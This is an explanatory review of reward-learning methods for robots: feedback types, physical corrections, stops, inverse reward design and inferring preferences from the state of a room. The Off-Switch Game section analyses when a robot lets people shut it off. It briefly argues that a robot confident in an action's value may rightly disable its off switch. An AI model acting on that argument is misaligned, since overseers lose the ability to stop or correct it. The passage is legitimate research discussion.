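Here *Q* is the reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s* and then behaving as usual, and *V* is the reward expected from behaving as usual throughout. If three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, the trainer gives the middle one +5 when the robot normally takes the worst action and −5 when it normally takes the best. This explains why praise for an action fades as the robot adopts it. But an action that the robot always takes scores zero, so this model also doesn't explain why people punished the dog whose behaviour was alright throughout. The resulting algorithm, COACH, adjusts the robot's behaviour without learning a reward function. It learned five behaviours on a small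 wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds.

Numerical ratings fit the choice model less well than approval does. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback and described each by a choice set and a grounding. For ratings from 1 to 10, the options are the ten possible ratings of a trajectory. All ten are grounded in that same trajectory, so they have the same reward. Under the 2020 equation, a person would give each rating with probability one in ten, however good or bad the trajectory was, and the robot would learn nothing from the rating.

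Metz and colleagues avoid this by setting the reward equal to the rating and training the robot to predict it, which treats the rating as a measurement. The choice model would still fail if each rating had its own typical trajectory, because a person who prefers better options would then always tend towards 10. Someone honestly rating how good something was has no reason to favour higher numbers.

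In an appendix, Metz and colleagues also tried ratings that depend on expectations, scoring a clip by how far it fell short of what an expert would have achieved. For the walking robots, these scores were nearly the same as ordinary reward totals, and the main experiments used the totals. Robots trained on ratings alone were competitive with those trained on comparisons, but both types lost accuracy quickly with added noise. Averaging the reward estimates from all six types of feedback matched the best single type in one environment and did no better than the average type in another. A program produced all the feedback from known rewards and expert behaviour, so the experiments did not test how people use a ten-point scale.

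### Pushing the robot's arm

Most controllers treated a push on a robot arm as a disturbance, so the arm gave way and then returned to its planned path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), which Dragan co-wrote, argued that people push a robot because its plan is wrong. If someone presses the arm down because it is carrying a mug too high, the arm should keep the mug low for the rest of the task.

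Their model gives the person and the robot a shared reward, from which it subtracts the person's effort:

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x, u_R, u_H) - \lambda \lVert u_H \rVert^2$$

The features φ describe the task, such as the height of the mug, and θ holds their weights, which the robot has to learn. The state of the arm is *x*, *u_R* is the robot's own action and *u_H* is the person's push. The likelihood of a push grows exponentially with the reward that would follow if the robot behaved optimally from then on. This takes too long to compute while someone is holding the arm, so Bajcsy and colleagues first turn the push into a trajectory that the person seems to want, ξ_H. They then move the weights towards its features:

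$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right)$$

Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the step.

Jeon and colleagues treat a physical correction as a choice from all the displacements the person could have given the arm. They write this set as *Q* − *Q*, the set of all differences between two arm positions. The grounding maps each displacement to a changed version of the robot's path that passes through the displaced point, keeps both ends fixed and otherwise differs as little as possible from the original.

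Take a path with three points between its fixed ends, and push the middle one down by 1. Let the outer two move down by *a* and *b*. If we measure change by how differently neighbouring points move, the grounding minimises

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 + (1-b)^2 + b^2$$

The minimum is at *a* = *b* = 0.5, so the three points move by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the total height along the path falls by 2. With α = 0.1, the update lowers the weight on height by 0.2, and the robot plans a lower path from then on. Bajcsy and colleagues measured change by acceleration instead, which produces a smoother bend, but the principle is the same.

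The researchers tested the method on ten people with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup, and the participants had to get the arm to keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table or avoid a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it returned to its old path, and the learning robot did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood them, participants gave the learning robot 5.1 and the other 1.7, but they did not find the learning robot any more predictable. The researchers had shown the participants the desired path in advance and had specified for the robot which two features mattered, one of which was its speed. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn a good deal from pushes when it already knows which features they might concern. It did not test whether people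 choose their pushes in the way the model assumes.

The 2020 reinterpretation omits the penalty for effort. The weight update has no such penalty either, but only because Bajcsy and colleagues use an approximation that in effect compares the corrected path with the robot's original path and ignores all other pushes. The reinterpretation includes those other pushes, which makes effort relevant.

Suppose a person can lower the mug by 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps, and lowers it by 1. Before the correction, the robot considers it equally likely that each step down is worth 2 to the person or that height doesn't matter to them. Beta is 1.

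| How the robot interprets the push | Resulting belief that the person wants the mug lower |
|---|---|
| A choice among all four pushes, with effort free | 0.06 |
| A choice among all four pushes, each costing the square of its size | 0.68 |
| A choice between the new path and the old one | 0.64 |

If pushing took no effort, someone who wanted the mug lower would probably have pushed it all the way down. A robot that ignores effort therefore takes a small push as evidence that the person doesn't care about the mug's height, which is absurd. Penalizing effort corrects this, but the reward in the 2020 model scores only the robot's trajectory, and effort is a property of the push. One could extend trajectories to include the person's actions. Jeon and colleagues mention the burden of giving feedback only as something for a robot to weigh when it decides which type to request.

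The last row of the table is improvement, in which a person makes the robot's trajectory somewhat better but not necessarily perfect. Ashesh Jain and colleagues taught robots with this kind of feedback in a 2015 paper, an approach known as coactive learning. Their algorithm treated the improved trajectory as a demonstration and took one small step towards it. In the reward-rational choice version, the choice set contains only the improved trajectory and the original, and the grounding leaves both unchanged. This assumes less about the person, who only needs to have improved the trajectory. It also gives a sensible answer in the mug example without a penalty for effort. Metz and colleagues use the same two-way constraint for what they call corrections, and it seems the safer way to interpret a push unless the robot has a good model of how tiring pushing is.

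### When the robot doesn't know the features

Adding more candidate rewards might also fix the problem in the first row of the table. A reward that peaks one step down would explain the small push, but the robot can infer it only if it is among the candidates. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, object to the 2020 approach mainly because it requires this kind of prior knowledge. For example, a robot whose only features are speed and distance to the goal can't learn that someone wants a cup upright, however often they straighten it.

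The alternative is a neural network that maps the robot's state directly to a reward. For each demonstration or correction, the method generates slightly distorted copies of the path and trains the network to score the person's version higher. It also trains the network to score a correction above the part of the robot's path it replaced. For rankings, it uses only the trajectories the person ranked.

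Mehta and Losey compared this method with an implementation of reward-rational choice that was given all the relevant features. Simulated people taught a robot arm two tasks, using two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Average regret, meaning the true reward lost compared with the ideal path, did not differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.548). This is encouraging for a method that started without the features, but it does not show that the two perform equally well.

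The tests with missing features did not include the 2020 approach as a baseline. In one, 500 simulated people each gave a demonstration and then ten comparisons. A method that lacked one of the three features got worse as it received more comparisons, because it attributed every answer to the two features it had. Mehta and Losey's network did better by the end, but the other method beat it when given all three features. A study in which 15 people taught a real robot arm also left out the 2020 approach. The evidence that the 2020 approach fails on unfamiliar tasks is therefore indirect, though any method with a fixed list of features should have the same weakness.

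The objection applies to that implementation more than to the choice model, which allows any function from trajectories to rewards, including a neural network. Mehta and Losey also use the Boltzmann rule for each pair of paths, and Metz and colleagues describe their method as based on reward-rational choice, but they replace the set of options. The robot considers the path it was following and some random variations on the one the person gave it, instead of every push the person might have made.

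## The off switch, proxy rewards and the state of the environment, from 2016

A person may switch a robot off instead of correcting it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed when a robot would let them. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, *U*. It can act at once and bypass the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

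Suppose *U* is equally likely to be 3 or −3. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Waiting is worth 1.5, because a person who never errs allows the action when it is worth 3 and stops it when it is worth −3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person no other option beats waiting, so the robot has no reason to disable its switch. The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's competence. A robot that is certain *U* is 3 would do worse by waiting for someone who sometimes presses the switch by mistake. Disabling the switch may be right in such a case, for example when a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.

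The game ends when the person presses the off switch, so it doesn't specify what the robot should learn from the press. But its model of people who make mistakes already contains the formula needed to work that out. The probability that the person allows the action is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), which is a Boltzmann choice between *U* and 0. Here β is inverted, so zero means a perfectly rational person.

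Jeon and colleagues extended this to whole trajectories. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was carrying out, ξ_R, and pressing for the one in which it halts and stands still until time runs out, ξ_off:

$$P(\text{off} \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{off}}))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{off}})) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R))}$$

Suppose standing still is worth 0, and carrying on is worth −3 under one candidate reward and +3 under another. With beta at 1, a person with the first reward presses the off switch with probability 0.95, and a person with the second presses it with probability 0.05. If the robot starts out giving the two rewards equal probability, a press raises the probability of the first to 0.95, and leaving the robot alone does the same for the second. The inference from leaving it alone is only safe if the person was watching and knew what the robot was about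 to do.

### What happens after the stop

Ghosal and colleagues model the same button differently. The person sees the robot's planned trajectory and chooses among all the available stopping times. The trajectory ends at the chosen time, so nothing after it affects the reward. Under the 2020 grounding, the robot keeps collecting the reward for the place where it stopped.

The groundings disagree whenever that place has a nonzero reward. For example, a robot on a rug has three steps left and is about to cross one more rug cell and then two clear ones when someone stops it. The candidate rewards are −1 and +1 per rug cell, equally likely at first, and beta is 1. Under the 2020 grounding, stopping means three more steps on the rug instead of one, so the robot's probability that the person dislikes the rug falls to 0.12. Under Ghosal's model, stopping avoids the remaining rug cell, so that probability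 rises to 0.81.

The right choice depends on what happens to the robot after it is stopped. If it is left blocking a doorway, standing there causes a real problem, so the trajectory should include that time. If the person is about to carry it away, ending the trajectory makes more sense. Neither choice is a safe default, because the same press can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which is used.

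### How much a stop reveals

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses the 2020 grounding and ranks stops last among the feedback types it compares. In the small two-feature grid, stops left more candidate rewards feasible than demonstrations, comparisons or corrections did, at every budget from 1 to 20 queries and with unlimited data. This is because a stop compares a trajectory only with a halted version of itself. If the trajectory never goes near lava, stopping it gives no information about lava, and further stops along the same route soon become redundant.

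A stop can still be useful if it comes at the right moment. When the learner received randomly chosen feedback in a set of lava mazes, stops led to better behaviour than comparisons. The stops were concentrated just before the robot entered lava, which had by far the largest weight in the true reward, while two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Larian and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that chooses the most informative mazes and feedback. On average, it needed 12 mazes to teach with stops and between 5 and 8 with the other types of feedback.

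*MAVRL* simulates a supervisor who reacts to what the robot has already done instead of choosing between two futures. Each action adds to a running total the reward it lost compared with the best available action, and older mistakes count for less. The higher the total, the more likely the supervisor is to stop the robot at each step. This suits a supervisor who gradually loses patience, while the 2020 model suits one who sees a disaster coming.

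The results depend heavily on the task and the amount of feedback. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to optimal, 64 stops alone scored 17, 15 and 42 in three gridworlds, the lowest of the four feedback types in each. With 256 stops, the scores were 84, 90 and 46. In two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed pendulum, stops did about as well as the other feedback types, even with equal amounts of feedback. Adding stops to demonstrations did not help in any of the three gridworlds when the researchers held the total amount of feedback fixed. It had appeared to help in all three when the combination had more feedback in total.

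### Choosing to switch off

Pressing the off switch carries more information if the person could have corrected the robot instead. Jeon and colleagues tested this meta-choice, the choice of which type of feedback to give, in their lava grids. Their model represents each type of feedback by the trajectories the person could produce with it, weighted by how likely they would be to choose each one. A separate coefficient, β₀, describes how reliably the person picks the better type.

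In the example where a press raised the robot's belief in the first reward to 0.95, the odds were about 20 to 1. If the person could also have corrected the robot, and every possible correction were worth −2 under the first reward and +3 under the second, the same press would raise the odds to about 37 to 1 with β₀ at 1. This is because someone with the first reward would usually choose the switch over a correction, while someone with the second would be slightly more likely to choose the correction.

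The lava grids produced the same pattern. Pressing the off switch made the robot more confident that lava was bad, while the robot learned from a correction how much reaching the goal mattered, because the person could have stopped it instead. The exact value of β₀ hardly affected the robot's beliefs as long as the simulated person had some skill at choosing.

People may also press the switch because it is easier than wrestling with a heavy robot arm, so a footnote in the 2020 paper suggests adding the person's effort to the model. Otherwise, the robot would treat a press made for convenience as evidence that every correction would have been bad.

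### Reward functions as evidence

Even an engineer who writes down a reward function is giving feedback. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with only those kinds of terrain. The robot then encounters lava, for which her function gives no useful guidance, and drives through it.

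Their remedy is to treat the written function, which they call a proxy reward, as evidence about what the engineer wants. They assume that she is likely to write a proxy to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde r)}[r(\xi)]\right)$$

Here *r̃* is the proxy, *r* the true reward, and π(ξ | *r̃*) the distribution of trajectories that the robot follows in training when it optimizes the proxy. If there was no lava in training, two true rewards that differ only in whether they penalize or reward lava lead to the same prediction about which proxy the engineer would choose. The proxy therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about lava, however carefully the engineer chose her weights for dirt and grass.

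The 2020 reinterpretation of inverse reward design changes little besides the notation. The choice set is every proxy the engineer could have written, and the grounding maps each proxy to the behaviour it produces in training. Putting these into the general choice equation gives the 2017 formula, with its missing denominator written out. Milli and Dragan worked on both papers, and inverse reward design may well have been a model for the later framework.

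That denominator is hard to compute because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every possible proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* offers two approximations. The first uses a sample of proxies. The second treats the proxy's training behaviour as if it were a set of β demonstrations, so a more competent engineer counts as having given more of them. In the terms of the 2020 model, the second approximation replaces a choice among proxies with a choice among trajectories.

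The experiments used a gridworld with no lava in the training maps and 5% lava in the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable weight for it. In another, two sensors agreed throughout training, but at test time one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A third version gave the robot only 50 raw measurements per cell, and a fourth gave it the output of a classifier trained on the three terrains found in training.

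The robot planned for the worst case among several reward functions drawn from its belief. If it had maximised average reward instead, it would have behaved exactly as if it were certain of the average reward function. The cautious robot largely avoided the lava in the first three versions, while a robot that took the proxy literally often drove into it. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

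Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. Its behaviour also depends on which outcome counts as zero, because the worst case has to be measured against a reference point. The researchers had to compare several reference points to find one that worked. No engineers took part in the experiments. The program drew the proxies at random in the two simpler versions, and the researchers set the values themselves in the others. The experiments therefore show what a robot can do with uncertainty about its reward, but they don't test whether engineers choose proxies in the way the equation assumes.

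Two extensions from 2018 change what the engineer has to do. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ellis Ratner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan let the engineer write a separate reward for each training environment. The robot then looks for a true reward that explains them all. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Sören Mindermann and colleagues have the robot show the engineer several reward functions and ask which is best. This makes the choice set explicit, so the robot no longer has to guess which proxies the engineer considered.

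### Three kinds of feedback for one robot arm

A case study in the 2020 paper shows how to combine a proxy reward with other feedback. It uses the robot arm from the paper's opening example, whose reward depends on efficiency, distance from a table and distance from a person. Jeon and colleagues consider 1,371 ways of weighting these features and use the constraint form to rule some out.

The first piece of feedback is a proxy reward that weights all three features equally. It produces the right motion in two training scenes, but so do many other weightings, some of which bring the arm too close to the person or the table in two new scenes. Next, the robot shows an inefficient path that stays close to the table, and the person supplies a more direct one. This improvement rules out weightings that sacrifice too much efficiency to stay near the table, but some wrong ones remain. Finally, the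 person chooses between two paths and picks the more efficient one. Every remaining weighting then produces the correct path in all four scenes.

The paper defines the first constraint using the true weights, which a robot would not know. This makes no difference here, because each weighting has a single best path in each scene. The robot can keep every weighting whose best paths match the proxy's.

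The case study shows that the feedback types can be combined without any special method, which was the main advantage claimed for the framework. But it is a single worked example with ideal answers and questions that suited it, so it can't show how quickly a real person would get the same result.

### What a room reveals

A robot can also learn from things people did before it arrived. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a room with an intact vase in the middle. Someone has been walking around the room, and most careless routes would have broken the vase. The robot can infer that the person wanted the vase intact, even if the robot's instructions mention only a door to reach.

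Their method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the observed state, *s*:

$$P(s \mid r) = \sum_{\xi \text{ ending in } s} P(\xi \mid r)$$

A Boltzmann-rational model of the person's actions gives the probability of each possible past. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), finds the reward function that makes the observed state most likely and adds it to the designer's specified reward, with a tuned weight.

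Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with following only the specified reward and with two methods for discouraging side effects. One method penalised any change in the environment's features, and the other penalised actions that made states unreachable.

| Task | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
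| The same, with a moving toy train to avoid | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no reward specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train running on batteries, with no reward specified for it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the apple task, the robot finds apples in a basket that was empty before, infers that someone wanted them there, and picks more. The penalties can't produce this behavior. It is impressive but may be unwelcome, since the robot might take up an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

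The far-off vase poses the opposite problem, because the person would never have gone near it, so finding it intact is no evidence of what they want. RLSP succeeded here too once it was no longer given the person's starting point and considered every possible one, because some routes then passed the vase. It also had to assume how long the person had been acting, and it learned little when the assumed time was too short. If the assumed time was too long, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at inferring tasks, since someone who gathers two apples in a hundred steps can't care much about apples.

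All of this took place in small gridworlds, with hand-chosen features and a complete model of how the environment works. The method also assumes that people created whatever they like in the environment, so it would not infer that they want oxygen in the atmosphere, because they did not put it there.

### When the reinterpretation changes the method

Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be all the states in which the robot might have found the environment. They ground each state in a uniform distribution over the pasts that lead to it. If *r̄*(*s*) is the average reward of those pasts, the model becomes

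$$P(s \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \bar r(s))}{\sum_{s'} \exp(\beta\, \bar r(s'))}$$

The reinterpretation is a different method from the original, and the two can disagree about which state is more likely. Suppose state X has two possible pasts, worth 2 and 0, and state Y has one, worth 1.5. Beta is 1 and actions have deterministic outcomes. The original method exponentiates the value of each past and then adds the results, so X has probability (e² + e⁰)/(e² + e⁰ + e^1.5), or 0.65. The reinterpretation averages the values first, which gives X a value of 1 and a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e^1.5), or 0.38.

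The paper acknowledges the change and says the two versions would be equivalent under a linear choice rule, with probability proportional to reward. That isn't quite right for the grounding it gives. Under a linear rule, the original gives X a probability of 2/3.5, or 0.57, while averaging gives 1/2.5, or 0.40. The two would agree if Y had two pasts worth 1.5 instead of one, because both states would then have the same number of pasts and averaging would divide both totals by two. The equivalence would hold in general if the model added up the rewards of the pasts, as the paper's prose describes, but a uniform distribution averages them.

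Averaging also brings back the weakness of the uniform grounding for instructions. A tidy room may have one sensible past and hundreds of aimless ones, which dominate the average even though hardly anyone would have acted that way. The original method weights each past by how likely it was, so the aimless ones count for little. In their rug grid, Jeon and colleagues show that the modified version can recover about as much as a correction or an instruction, but they did not try it on Shah's tasks.

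The 2019 method may not need a new choice set. It already models a person as choosing among trajectories, as in a demonstration, except that the robot sees only the final state and has to sum over the trajectories that could have led to it. This reading leaves the method unchanged and still uses the Boltzmann model, so it seems the better way to bring the state of the environment into the framework.
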